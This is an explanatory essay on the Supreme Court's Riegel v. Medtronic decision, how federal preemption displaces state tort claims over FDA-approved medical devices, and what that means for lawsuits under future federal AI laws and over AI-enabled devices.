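# Riegel v. Medtronic and Federal Preemption of Tort Claims as a Precedent for AI Liability

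## What did the Supreme Court decide in Riegel v. Medtronic, and why?

In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the US Supreme Court held 8 to 1 that patients generally cannot sue the maker of a medical device under state law over its design or label if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed and approved them before sale. The decision bears on artificial intelligence because Congress is discussing federal AI rules, and whether people harmed by AI could still sue under state law may depend on how closely those rules resemble the device statute. The logic of *Riegel* also applies beyond devices. In 2026, the Court held in *Monsanto v. Durnell* that federal pesticide-labeling law bars state failure-to-warn claims, as the law firm McGuireWoods reported in *SCOTUS Rules State Failure-to-Warn Claims Barred by Federal Labeling Requirements*.

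### Tort claims and preemption

A tort claim is a civil lawsuit for compensation for an injury. State common law, which judges have built up case by case, governs most tort claims in the United States. In a negligence claim, the injured person argues that the product's maker failed to take reasonable care. In a strict liability claim, the maker can be liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product even if the maker took reasonable care.

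Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law under the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for Congress, divides it into two types. Express preemption happens when Congress includes a preemption clause in a statute, specifying which state laws the statute displaces. Implied preemption needs no such clause. It happens when federal regulation covers a whole field, such as nuclear safety, and leaves no room for state law. It also happens when state and federal law conflict, either because a company cannot obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. A statute with a preemption clause can still displace other state laws by implication. Congress can also write a savings clause, which protects certain state laws from displacement.

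Judges have traditionally presumed against preemption in areas such as health and safety, which the states governed first, unless Congress clearly intended it. Adkins and colleagues note that the Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, and that in 2016 it seemed to drop the presumption for cases about preemption clauses. Riegel is such a case, and the decision depends almost entirely on how the Court read one word in the clause.

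### The Medical Device Amendments of 1976

From 1938, drug makers needed federal clearance before they could sell a new drug, but device makers did not, and it was largely left to the states to supervise new devices. By the 1960s and 1970s devices had become more complex, and some had failed badly. The best-known failure was the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive that went on sale in 1970. About 2.2 million American women used it over the next four years. A House committee attributed 16 deaths and 25 miscarriages to it by mid-1975, and by early 1976 the committee counted more than 500 lawsuits seeking over $400 million. California had already passed a law in 1970 that required approval of medical devices before sale, and by 1976 there were 13 state statutes on devices.

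Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which sort devices by risk. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages and examination gloves, need only meet general rules like labeling requirements. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, must also meet special controls like performance standards. Class III devices, such as replacement heart valves, support or sustain life or carry a potentially unreasonable risk of injury, and the lighter rules would not give enough assurance that they are safe.

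The preemption clause, section 360k(a) of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, bars states from creating or keeping in force, "with respect to a device", any "requirement" that meets two conditions. The state requirement must be "different from, or in addition to" a federal requirement that applies to the device, and it must relate to the device's safety or effectiveness or to another matter that the federal requirements cover. The next subsection lets the FDA exempt a state requirement that is stricter than the federal one or that local conditions make necessary. The clause does not define "requirement" or mention lawsuits, juries or damages.

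### Approval and clearance

Under the 1976 statute, a new Class III device normally needs premarket approval, the FDA's full review of safety and effectiveness. The maker submits an application, usually several volumes long, with all the studies of the device that it knows of or ought to know of, a full account of the components and manufacturing process, and the proposed label. FDA staff may ask for more data or send the file to outside experts. They approve the device only if, after weighing its probable benefits against its probable risks, they find "reasonable assurance" that it is safe and effective. The Department of Justice said in its brief in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* that about 60% of applications succeed. The Court relied on a figure of 1,200 hours for the average review, which came from a 1987 congressional hearing and was by then two decades old.

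After approval, the maker may not change the device's design, manufacturing process or label in a way that affects safety or effectiveness without the FDA's permission. A narrow exception, described in the Congressional Research Service report *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.*, lets the maker introduce certain changes that make the device safer before the FDA has ruled on them. The maker must also report deaths, serious injuries and new studies to the FDA, which can withdraw its approval.

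Most new devices skip this review. Congress let devices already on sale in 1976 stay on the market until the FDA required approval for them. To avoid giving their makers an advantage, it also let in new devices that were "substantially equivalent" to them. The FDA checks equivalence through a process called 510(k) clearance, which took it about 20 hours on average. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, used figures from the 1990s to put the cost of clearance at $50 to $2,000 per device, compared with $111,000 to $828,000 for premarket approval. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices and gave premarket approval to 32. A rule that covers only approved devices therefore covers about one new device in a hundred, though these tend to be the ones patients' lives depend on.

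### Lohr: the cleared pacemaker

The Supreme Court first dealt with the device clause in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996). Lora Lohr depended on a Medtronic pacemaker that failed in December 1990, probably because of a defect in the lead, which carries the signal to the heart. She needed emergency surgery and sued Medtronic under Florida law. When the FDA cleared the lead in 1982, it told Medtronic by letter that clearance did "not in any way denote official FDA approval of your device".

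Medtronic argued that clearance nonetheless amounted to a federal design requirement and so displaced the state claim. All nine justices let the design claim proceed, and five also allowed the claims about manufacturing and failure to warn, by the Federalist Society's tally. The design claim survived because the FDA had not required the lead to take any particular form. Its staff had compared the lead with an older one, and nobody at the agency had formally reviewed whether either was safe. Federal rules on labeling and good manufacturing practice did apply to the lead, but they also applied to almost every other device, and the majority held that such general rules did not displace Florida's ordinary duties of care.

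The case only partly settled the bigger question of whether common-law tort duties count as "requirements" under the clause. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, thought that few if any ever would. The other five thought that they could. Justice Stephen Breyer, who supplied the deciding vote on both points, gave the example of a federal rule that calls for a two-inch wire in a hearing aid. The clause would displace a state agency's rule requiring a one-inch wire. A jury award of damages because the maker did not use a one-inch wire would have the same effect on the maker, and Breyer saw no reason why Congress would give a single jury a power that it had taken away from state regulators.

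### The catheter

Riegel v. Medtronic raised the question again, this time about a device with premarket approval. The FDA approved Medtronic's Evergreen Balloon Catheter, which doctors use to open clogged arteries, in 1994 and approved changes to its label in 1995 and 1996. In 1996 Charles Riegel had a heart attack, and shortly afterwards his doctor used the catheter on his right coronary artery, which was diffusely diseased and heavily calcified. The label advised against use in such arteries and warned doctors not to exceed the rated burst pressure of eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated the catheter five times, to 10 atmospheres, and it ruptured on the fifth. Riegel developed a heart block, went on life support and underwent emergency bypass surgery.

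Charles Riegel and his wife Donna sued Medtronic in 1999 in a federal court in New York, under New York common law. The trial judge held that federal law preempted their claims of strict liability, breach of implied warranty, and negligence in design, testing, labeling and sale. The judge allowed the claims that Medtronic had broken an express warranty and had departed from federal standards in making the catheter, but later decided both for Medtronic without a trial. An appeals court agreed. Medtronic might well have won in front of a jury by blaming the doctor, but no jury ever considered whether the catheter was badly designed or labeled. Charles Riegel died before the case reached the Supreme Court, and Donna Riegel carried it on.

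### Did federal law impose requirements on this device?

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, took a two-part test from the wording of the clause. The claims were preempted only if a federal requirement applied to the catheter and a state requirement differed from it or added to it.

Scalia identified the federal requirement by contrasting premarket approval with the clearance process in Lohr. An FDA rule, *Exemptions from Federal Preemption of State and Local Medical Device Requirements* (1978), limits preemption to cases where there are federal requirements "applicable to a particular device". Scalia reasoned that premarket approval fits that description. FDA staff examine the individual device for safety, whereas clearance exempts a device from that examination. Once the FDA approves a device, the maker must build it with almost no deviation from the application, because that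 is the form the FDA found safe and effective. The approved specification is therefore a federal requirement for that device. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the lone dissenter, disputed what counts as a state requirement, but not this part of the reasoning.

### Are tort duties "requirements"?

Scalia concluded that common-law duties are "requirements" under the device clause. He applied a general rule that when Congress refers to a state's "requirements", it includes the duties imposed by the state's common law, unless there is some indication otherwise. A court can award damages only against a company that has broken a legal duty, and the prospect of damages influences conduct much as a regulation does. Five justices had read the device clause this way in Lohr, and the Court had read similar wording the same way in cases about cigarettes and pesticides. New York's negligence and strict liability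 law would have made Medtronic liable for selling the catheter in exactly the form the FDA had approved, so it imposed a requirement "different from, or in addition to" the federal one.

As a narrower fallback, the Riegels argued that the duty to take reasonable care is not a requirement "with respect to" a device, because it applies to all products. The FDA's own rule gave them some support, since it exempts state requirements of general applicability, such as electrical codes, from preemption. So did Lohr, where the majority had said that Florida's duties escaped preemption because they were so general. Scalia replied that when New York applies a general duty to a catheter, it maintains that duty with respect to the catheter, and that the Lohr majority had expressly declined to say that general duties could never be preempted. He also pointed to another part of the FDA's rule, which covers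 state duties set by "court decision". This part of the opinion is probably the least satisfying, because Scalia admitted that the government had not convincingly explained why an electrical code should survive and the law of negligence should not, and he ended by setting the exception aside as a source of "confusion".

### The argument about juries

Scalia also argued that the result made sense. If anything, he wrote, tort law deserves less protection from preemption than a state regulation does. A regulator can be expected to weigh the additional lives a more effective device will save against the extra harm it does. A jury hears from the injured patient and "sees only the cost of a more dangerous design", while the patients whom the design helped "are not represented in court".

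For example, the FDA approved a heart pump for children with failing hearts under a humanitarian exemption, although fewer than half of the children who used it survived. The Department of Justice explained that the alternatives also had high death rates. A jury that heard about one dead child might easily find the maker liable, and if enough juries did so, the maker might withdraw the pump. The department similarly said that each warning added to a label can distract from more important ones or scare patients away from a treatment that would help them.

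The argument has force where experts have weighed benefits against risks, as they do in premarket approval. But Scalia overlooks what the defendant can tell the jury. A maker can describe the patients its device helped, and in most states it can use a compliance defense, offering FDA approval as evidence that it took due care. Ginsburg raised the possibility of that defense in her dissent. Stevens, who voted with the majority, did not join this part of the opinion. He pointed out that juries apply rules rather than make them, so no single jury sets a standard. In his view, the requirement is the underlying common-law rule, and a verdict is at most a reason for a company to change its product.

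### Stevens: a text that outran its authors

Stevens reached a different conclusion from Ginsburg, although he agreed with her about nearly all of the history. He found no sign that Congress in 1976 thought lawsuits were holding back new devices, or that it had decided to sacrifice injured patients' claims to get more devices. Scalia suggested that Congress cared less about injured patients than about those who would go without new devices if juries could apply the tort law of 50 states to every innovation. Stevens called this the Court's own policy argument. Scalia replied that he was not advancing it, only saying that the text would be the best evidence of Congress's motives if one had to guess at them.

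Even so, Stevens thought the clause covered the Riegels' claims. He said its text covered ground "not actually envisioned by its authors", and he felt bound by the words in such cases. So one of the eight votes for preemption came from a justice who believed Congress had not intended to preempt these claims. I think this is the uncomfortable part of the precedent for anyone drafting a new statute, because a legislature can end a class of lawsuits without discussing them if it uses a word the Court has already interpreted.

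### Ginsburg's dissent

Ginsburg began from the presumption against preemption and read the clause as a response to state regulation of devices, particularly California's. When Congress wrote the device statute, some states were running their own approval schemes, and the clause, together with the FDA's power to grant exemptions, put those schemes under federal control. A House committee had named California's requirements as ones the FDA should allow to continue. Congress also knew about the Dalkon Shield lawsuits, which were in the news while it debated the bill, and she found no hint in the record that anyone wanted to stop such suits.

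Ginsburg's strongest evidence was the history of drug regulation. Congress had required clearance of new drugs since 1938, and later of food additives, color additives and animal drugs, all without a preemption clause. Patients kept suing drug makers throughout. She argued that drug approval is at least as rigorous as device approval, so Congress cannot have thought a federal finding of safety was incompatible with a state lawsuit. In her view, the drug laws lacked the preemption clause that the device statute had because no state had set up an approval scheme for drugs. Scalia replied that if Congress had wanted devices and drugs treated alike, it could have written one clause for both. He added that it was still unsettled whether drug approval preempts any lawsuits. The following year, in Wyeth v. Levine, the Court let a suit over an approved drug's label stand.

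Ginsburg also pointed out that Congress created no federal right to compensation in 1976, so a patient who loses the state claim has nothing in its place unless the maker broke the FDA's rules. She found it hard to believe that Congress would take this remedy from so many people "without comment". Scalia replied that the preemption clause does exactly this by its terms, and that a law needs no committee report to take effect.

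Scalia and Ginsburg also differed over how to treat the FDA's position on preemption, which had changed. In 1997 the agency's chief counsel, Margaret Porter, wrote that approval and tort liability usually operate independently, and that even thorough regulation may miss problems with a device. By 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service, the agency was telling courts that premarket approval "sets a ceiling as well as a floor". Ginsburg gave the new position little weight because it departed from a long-held one. Scalia said he did not need to rely on it because the statute was clear.

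She thought a maker like Medtronic could still invoke conflict preemption, in addition to the compliance defense, if it could identify a real conflict between the patient's theory and the FDA's approval. The maker would have to prove its defense in each case, whereas the majority's rule ends the suit at the outset, however strong the evidence against the device.

Ginsburg wrote in a footnote that the ruling did not address cases where evidence of a defect emerges only after approval. At oral argument, the justices had discussed a manufacturer that discovers a danger before the FDA learns of it or acts on it. Such a manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries to the agency, but in Ginsburg's reading the Court had not decided whether patients injured in the meantime could sue.

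## Who can still sue over an approved device, and what do critics say?

Patients can still sue over a device with premarket approval if the maker broke the FDA's rules. Scalia wrote in *Riegel* that a state may award damages for such a breach, because the state duty then parallels the federal one instead of adding to it. Lawyers call such a suit a parallel claim. Suppose the FDA approved a catheter with walls of a certain thickness and the maker shipped thinner ones. A patient whose catheter ruptured could bring a parallel claim, but not if the catheter had matched the approved design, however dangerous that design turned out to be. The justices did not say what a parallel claim must contain because, as the Congressional Research Service noted, the Riegels had not made the argument in the lower courts.

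### The gap between Riegel and Buckman

An earlier Supreme Court decision, *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), blocks part of this route. Patients accused a consultant of lying to the FDA to get bone screws cleared. The Court held that they could not sue under state law over fraud on the agency, because the device law reserves its enforcement to the federal government.

A federal trial judge in Minnesota wrote that *Riegel* and *Buckman* together leave "a narrow gap" for patients' claims, and the Eighth Circuit adopted the passage in *In Re Medtronic Inc* (2010). The preemption clause bars a claim unless the conduct at issue violated the federal statute, and *Buckman* bars a claim brought *because* the conduct violated that statute. A claim therefore survives only if the same conduct broke both an FDA rule and a state duty that would exist even without the FDA.

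Manufacturing claims fit the gap best, because state law has long made companies liable for products that depart from their design. In *Bausch v. Stryker* (2010), the Seventh Circuit let a patient with a hip implant bring such a claim. The trade report *Petition Expected in Parallel Claims Case; Pleading, Preemption Issues Divide Circuits* described appeals courts as split over these cases, including over how much detail a patient must give in the complaint. The approved specifications are mostly confidential, so a patient may not be able to identify the rule the maker broke until the maker hands over its documents. A judge who requires the patient to name the rule first will dismiss the case before that happens. Law professor Demetria Frank-Jackson argued in 2011 that federal pleading standards had added another hurdle for patients whom *Riegel* had already left with little recourse.

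### Failure to report injuries

A maker that learns its device is injuring people and does not tell the FDA has clearly broken the agency's reporting rule. It is harder for an injured patient to show that the maker also broke a matching state duty. State law requires makers to warn doctors and patients, but a claim that the maker should have warned them directly would require warnings beyond the label the FDA approved. Patients have therefore argued that the maker should have warned doctors indirectly, by reporting to the FDA.

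The Ninth Circuit accepted this argument in *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013). Richard Stengel said a Medtronic pain pump had injured him and that Medtronic had known of the danger but had not reported it. A trial judge in Arizona and a three-judge panel ruled for Medtronic, but the Ninth Circuit reheard the case with a larger panel and let the claim proceed. It reasoned that Arizona's duty of reasonable care can include warning a third party, in this case the FDA. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in June 2014, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Reinforces Need for Robust Adverse Event Reporting Process* (2014).

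Four years later the Arizona Supreme Court disagreed. According to Justia's *Conklin v. Medtronic, Inc*, the court reasoned that only federal law requires a maker to send injury reports to the FDA, so a claim based on missing reports amounts to enforcing federal law, and *Buckman* bars it. A state's highest court has final authority over that state's law, so *Conklin* replaced the Ninth Circuit's reading of Arizona law, but it did not settle the question elsewhere. The Fifth Circuit had allowed a similar claim in 2011, and the Eleventh Circuit rejected one in 2017. Whether a patient can sue a company for failing to report injuries to the FDA may therefore depend on where the patient lives.

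Even where judges allow the claim, the patient has to show that a report would have made a difference, and doctors can learn from a report only if the FDA publishes it. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) describes a program under which makers of about 100 types of device sent summary reports to a database that the FDA kept from the public between 1999 and 2019. The program excluded reports of deaths but collected 5.8 million others, while the public database received 8.2 million reports over the same period.

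### The Sprint Fidelis leads

The Sprint Fidelis lead was a wire connecting an implanted defibrillator to the heart. The Georgetown law professor David Vladeck (2009) told a House subcommittee in his testimony, *Medical Device Safety Act of 2009*, that about 250,000 people had received one between 2004 and 2007. The leads tended to fracture, which could stop the defibrillator from firing when the patient needed it or make it fire for no reason. One woman received 54 shocks in an hour. By 2009, when no patient had yet had the lead for four years, Medtronic acknowledged that about 5% had failed, and an independent analysis put the figure at 12%. Vladeck counted at least nine deaths from the defect and four more during operations to remove the lead. Such an operation could cost $15,000, and Medtronic offered to pay only for the new lead.

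The patients' complaint, as the Eighth Circuit recounted it, said Medtronic was slow to admit the problem. Robert Hauser, a Minneapolis heart specialist, published evidence that the lead broke more often than others and took his concerns to Medtronic and the FDA. Medtronic wrote to doctors that surgical technique might be to blame. In May 2007 it asked the FDA to approve a modified lead, allegedly without mentioning the high failure rate. The FDA approved the new lead in July, but Medtronic kept selling the old version. It filed 120 injury reports in September and recalled the lead in October.

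Patients across the country sued Medtronic. MPR News' *Judge dismisses suits against Medtronic* (2009) reports that about 1,200 of the cases went to one federal judge in Minnesota, Richard Kyle, who dismissed them in January 2009. A Minnesota state judge dismissed more than 600 others that October, according to Medtech Insight's *Judge Wields Pre-emption To Dismiss Medtronic Fidelis Claims*.

The Eighth Circuit upheld Kyle's ruling in October 2010. The patients wanted more warnings than the FDA had approved, which the judges treated as plainly adding a state requirement to a federal one. The patients also objected that Medtronic had kept selling the old lead after it had a better one, but the FDA had never told the company to stop. Wisconsin's highest court had rejected a similar claim about a Medtronic defibrillator in *Blunt v. Medtronic*, which Goodwin's *Medical Device Preemption After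 Riegel* (2009) discusses. The Eighth Circuit also held that *Buckman* barred any claim based on the late injury reports.

The remaining claim concerned manufacturing. The patients said they could not identify the exact specification Medtronic had broken because the FDA's file was confidential, and the majority held that their complaint was too vague to proceed. Medtronic pointed out in its *Opposition to Appellants' Petition for Rehearing or Rehearing En Banc* that the one partial dissenter, Judge Michael Melloy, had disagreed only about this claim. These rulings left the patients with little power to make Medtronic pay, but they may still have been paid, since Medtech Insight reported a "comprehensive" Fidelis settlement.

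### Why drug patients can still sue

The year after *Riegel*, the Supreme Court reached the opposite result for a drug in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm after a clinic injected her with Phenergan, Wyeth's nausea drug, in a way that let it reach an artery. A jury found that the label should have warned more strongly against that method. Wyeth argued that the FDA had approved the label, but the Court let the verdict stand. The drug statute has no preemption clause like the one for devices, so Wyeth had to show an actual conflict between federal and state law. Wyeth could not show one, because an FDA rule lets a drug maker strengthen a warning before the agency approves the change.

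Device makers have a similar option for some changes that improve safety, but the Eighth Circuit found that this did not help patients with the Sprint Fidelis lead. Even if federal law allowed Medtronic to add a warning, a state that made the warning compulsory would be adding a requirement, which the clause forbids. The text of the clause therefore explains the different outcomes better than any difference in how freely the two kinds of company can change their labels.

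The FDA doesn't examine devices more thoroughly than drugs, either. Vladeck told Congress that drugs usually go through at least two clinical trials with thousands of patients, while devices often win approval on a single smaller one. *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials*, a study of new high-risk heart devices approved between 2005 and 2020, found that only 59 of the 165 main trials, or 36%, assigned patients to treatments at random. *Nonconcurrent Control Use in FDA Approval of High-Risk Medical Devices* identified 52 devices, 21 of them life-supporting, that the FDA approved between 2019 and 2023 by comparing results with past patients or a fixed target. Randomizing patients to an implant can be difficult or unethical, so weaker trials may be the best available. But the case for preemption depends on experts having already weighed benefits against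 risks, and they had less evidence for these devices.

### Compensation, uniformity and new devices

The most common criticism of *Riegel* is that injured patients bear the cost themselves. Vladeck pointed out that when Congress has clearly meant to replace state lawsuits, as it did for vaccine injuries and major nuclear accidents, it has generally provided a federal remedy. Ginsburg noted that it provided none for devices. Sharkey (2008), in *What Riegel Portends for FDA Preemption of State Law Products Liability Claims*, observed that the majority treated tort law as a competing form of regulation and never engaged with its role in compensating people. If lawsuits only regulate, it makes sense to ask whether a jury or the FDA does it better, but the FDA's expertise does not answer the criticism about compensation, because the agency does not pay patients' hospital bills.

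Defenders of preemption reply that lawsuits also harm patients who never get a device because its maker feared being sued. The Heritage Foundation's *Killing Americans by Stifling Medical Innovation* credited preemption with creating a uniform national system that encourages investors to fund expensive new devices. Trade groups argue that a jury verdict can put a company in an impossible position. If a jury in one state finds a label inadequate, the maker generally cannot change it without the FDA's permission, and a jury in another state may want a different label.

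Vladeck answered that the industry had done well without preemption. From 1976 until the mid-1990s nobody suggested that the device law displaced state lawsuits, and courts then disagreed about it until 2008, yet American companies kept producing new devices. Vladeck also disputed the argument that fear of lawsuits would lead makers to give doctors too many warnings. He cited senior FDA drug officials, who told congressional investigators that companies usually want to say less about risk than the agency does. Merck spent over a year resisting a stronger warning about heart risks on its painkiller Vioxx because it expected sales could fall by half.

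The uniformity argument is strongest for designs and labels, which a company cannot easily vary from state to state. It is much weaker against claims that the company built the device wrongly or hid injuries from the FDA, because the duties behind those claims are already the same in every state.

### Dangers that appear after approval

Vladeck's main example of a danger discovered too late was the death of Joshua Oukrop, a student with a genetic heart condition whose Guidant defibrillator short-circuited in 2005. Guidant had received 25 reports of the same failure and had fixed the flaw in new units three years earlier, but it still sold its old stock and did not tell doctors about the flaw. About 24,000 patients relied on the same model. Oukrop's family sued and settled, but Vladeck thought *Riegel* would now defeat such a case.

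In *Riegel*, Medtronic's lawyer answered this kind of example by saying that the FDA can withdraw its approval if a safer device comes along, or leave both on the market if the older one still suits some patients. The agency can also order a recall. Vladeck replied that the FDA rarely uses this power because it is so limited, and that companies start most recalls themselves, often after bad publicity from lawsuits. He also cited a fall in FDA enforcement, from 121 criminal prosecutions in 1991–1993 to none in 2004–2007, and from 1,788 warning letters in 1993 to 467 in 2007. These figures cover everything the FDA regulates, so they are only indirect evidence about devices. A recall power helps patients only if the agency learns of the danger and acts, and the agency depends largely on the manufacturer for that information.

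### Later changes to a device

The FDA approved Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis lead in 2004 through a supplement, which is an application to change an approved device, and never reviewed it as a new device. It was one of a series of thinner leads approved as supplements after the FDA approved Medtronic's Transvene lead system in 1993. Critics say that such changes are approved too easily. The usual reply is that the FDA applies the same legal standard to a supplement as to an original application, as the Eighth Circuit noted.

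But a supplement can meet the same standard with less new clinical evidence than an original approval. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* counted 373 original approvals between 2008 and 2019 and 10,776 supplements, or about 29 per device. One heart device had 307. Only 132 supplements were "panel-track", the type the FDA uses for major changes that need substantial new clinical data. The total overstates the problem, because about two-thirds of the supplements were short notices that mostly concern manufacturing. Still, over 3,000 others went through routes that do not normally require substantial new clinical data, and a patient injured by one of those changes faces the same preemption clause as a patient injured by the original device.

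### The FDA's change of position

Critics also point to the FDA's reversal on whether approval displaces lawsuits. Vladeck complained that the agency changed its position in court briefs without consulting the public or the states. In a 2004 brief in *Horn v. Thoratec*, a case about a heart pump, the FDA said that its earlier view had not taken enough account of how detailed premarket approval is, and that court decisions since *Lohr* had influenced the agency.

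The FDA's reversal did not affect Scalia's reading of the statute. It matters more for the policy argument, because the agency's 1997 warning about missed dangers is just as true when the approval process is detailed. The agency changed its position on drugs again after *Wyeth*. In 2011 it concluded that it could not justify the preemption statements it had attached to some of its labeling rules, according to the Congressional Research Service.

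### The Medical Device Safety Act of 2009

Congress could undo *Riegel* by changing the statute it interpreted. Members introduced the Medical Device Safety Act in both chambers in 2009, as H.R. 1346 and S. 540, to restore patients' right to sue under state law over approved devices. Vladeck supported the House bill in his testimony, and Heritage opposed it, arguing that lawsuits would keep useful devices from patients. The Act did not pass, and neither did another House bill, H.R. 4816. By January 2012 nobody had introduced a similar bill in the next Congress. The clause's wording has not changed since Scalia interpreted it.

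### What happened after the liability rules changed?

Most of this debate relied on individual cases, but economists have since tested parts of it. Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. When a company faced mass litigation over a type of device, it became about 40% less likely to apply to the FDA with a new product of that type in a given year. The drop among its competitors was about half as large. The slowdown lasted as long as the litigation, typically about seven years, and then faded. It did not spread to other types of device, and the companies did not patent less. So lawsuits do delay new devices, as Heritage feared, but the damage seems fairly limited.

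The economists then used *Riegel* as a natural experiment, comparing approved devices, which the ruling protected, with high-risk devices that had only 510(k) clearance and were not protected. After 2008, lawsuits over approved devices fell relative to lawsuits over cleared ones. Among approved devices, the link between lawsuits and fewer new products also disappeared, perhaps because the remaining suits concerned manufacturing more than design.

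The economists also found signs that litigation makes devices safer. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of reported problems for devices introduced during or after a wave of lawsuits, and companies filed more safety-related patents while the lawsuits were going on. The first result is shaky because the economists did not know how many patients used each device, and doctors may have avoided using the newer devices on the sickest people.

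Gentry and McMichael (2020) found, in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, that after *Riegel* the FDA's approvals in high-risk product categories rose relative to those in low-risk ones, which suggests that companies responded to their new immunity. Doctors also changed how they used devices, in a way consistent with liability shifting from manufacturers to them. The number of approvals cannot show whether companies gave patients better access to treatment, as defenders of *Riegel* could argue, or took more risks with them, as critics could.

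A third study, Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators*, compared types of device that the FDA moved to a lower risk class with similar types that stayed put or moved later. After moves from Class II to Class I, the rate at which new firms entered the market rose by 200%, and adverse events fell significantly, according to a summary from the Cato Institute (2023). Rogers suggests that companies took more care because they were more exposed to lawsuits. After moves from Class III to Class II, however, some adverse event rates rose. These moves are more relevant to *Riegel* because they can take a device out of premarket approval, and so out of the ruling's protection. But they also loosen regulation, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of lawsuits.

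There is therefore little causal evidence on the most important question, whether *Riegel* left patients better or worse off. Answering it would require comparing injury rates per device in use before and after 2008, but Galasso and Luo note that detailed sales data typically cover only five to seven years of the period they studied, and only some of the devices.

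## Which federal AI laws would block state lawsuits under Riegel's test?

Under *Riegel*, federal law blocks a state lawsuit when a federal requirement applies to the particular product and the state duty differs from or adds to it. For 18 years that test mattered mainly to makers of medical devices. The U.S. Supreme Court applied it to weedkiller labels in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, decided 7 to 2 on June 25, 2026. The decision gives a better idea of how the Court would read a similar clause in an AI law.

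### Why an approved pesticide label counts as a requirement

John Durnell used Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. He sued in Missouri, arguing that the label should have warned of cancer. A jury awarded him $1.25 million. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved the label without a cancer warning in 1974. Since 1991 it had repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, the active ingredient, is unlikely to cause cancer, although the World Health Organization's cancer agency calls it a probable carcinogen.

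The federal pesticide statute bars states from imposing labeling "requirements" that are "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Both sides accepted that a state tort duty counts as a requirement, so they disputed what federal law required. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, reasoned that the EPA cannot register a pesticide until it finds that the label contains every warning needed to protect health. The maker must then use that label, and it risks civil and criminal penalties if it changes a safety warning without permission. He concluded that the approved label is a federal requirement and that a Missouri duty to add a cancer warning goes beyond it. Kavanaugh called *Riegel* "dispositive" because the FDA reviews device labels in much the same way and the two preemption clauses are nearly identical.

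Kavanaugh also distinguished *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), in which the Court had declined to throw out farmers' claims that a pesticide stunted their crops. He reasoned that the EPA had not reviewed whether that pesticide worked, whereas it does review safety. This reading could matter a great deal for AI, because an approval would displace state law only on the questions the agency examined.

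Durnell raised the problem of evidence that appears after approval, which Ginsburg thought *Riegel* had left open. Kavanaugh answered that the EPA can deal with such evidence. Makers must report new evidence of harm, the agency can demand more data or a new label, and it must review each registration every 15 years. Anyone can petition the agency to cancel a registration and go to court if it refuses. The FDA could likewise have withdrawn its approval of the catheter in *Riegel*, yet the approval still counted as a requirement. Kavanaugh added that the law does not ordinarily punish people afterwards for doing what the government told them to do.

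As critics said of *Riegel*, this does not compensate people injured while the agency is slow or mistaken. The EPA's work on glyphosate has not always held up either. In 2022 a federal appeals court threw out its 2020 interim decision on the chemical.

### Jackson's dissent and Thomas's doubt

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought the majority had picked the wrong federal requirement. The statute forbids the sale of a "misbranded" pesticide, which includes one whose label lacks a necessary warning. Missouri's duty to warn requires the same, so in her view Durnell had a parallel claim.

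Jackson relied on a provision that makes registration initial evidence of compliance, which others can rebut, but not a defense to a charge of breaking the statute. She argued that approval cannot settle what a label must contain if an approved label can still be illegal. The EPA had already penalized Monsanto over a Roundup label it approved in 1999, because the product could leak onto the user and the label did not mention that danger. Jackson pointed out that the device statute has no such provision and that the Riegels had not brought a parallel claim, so she did not think *Riegel* controlled the case.

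Kavanaugh read the provision as covering only the EPA's own enforcement actions. He thought the EPA would be very unlikely to penalize a maker for using an approved label. The leaking product is evidence against that view, but he had seven votes. A legislator who wants federal approval of AI models not to block lawsuits should therefore mention lawsuits in the statute, since a provision that approval is "no defense" may not be enough.

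Justice Clarence Thomas joined the majority but wrote separately to question whether an agency's decision can displace state law at all. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, treaties and federal "Laws", and only Congress and the president make laws. Thomas accepted that states probably should not force companies to contradict a federal decision that binds them. No other justice joined his opinion, but if a majority ever shared his doubt, it would threaten the power of any AI law to block state lawsuits when an agency sets the requirements model by model.

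Cardozo School of Law professor Michael Herz warned in The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* against reading *Durnell* as a general rule that states are powerless once a federal agency has found a product safe. The pesticide clause covers only labels and packaging. States may still ban a pesticide, and the tens of thousands of people with pending Roundup suits can pursue theories other than failure to warn. An AI law modeled on the device clause would block more claims, because that clause also covers design.

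### Medical devices that use AI

The device clause already applies to AI-enabled medical devices. If the FDA gives such a device premarket approval, *Riegel* protects its maker as it does the makers of other approved devices. But few AI-enabled devices go through that review. Most reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which under *Lohr* does not preempt ordinary design claims, or through de novo classification, the FDA's route for low- to moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on the market. In 2018, for example, the FDA used the de novo route for IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image.

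De novo devices fall between the devices in *Lohr* and *Riegel*. The FDA judges whether one is safe and effective, which it does not do in the same way for clearance. It can also set special controls, such as testing or labeling rules. But those controls apply to every later device of the same type, and the maker is not tied to one approved design as closely as Medtronic was.

The Supreme Court has never ruled on these devices. Simon, Shachar and Cohen (2024), in *Innovating Preemption or Preempting Innovation?*, predicted that it would probably reject preemption for them, given its growing focus on statutory text. They also argued that it should, because makers who have to pay for injuries have a reason to prevent them, and lawsuits provide a backstop if regulators miss a danger in a new technology.

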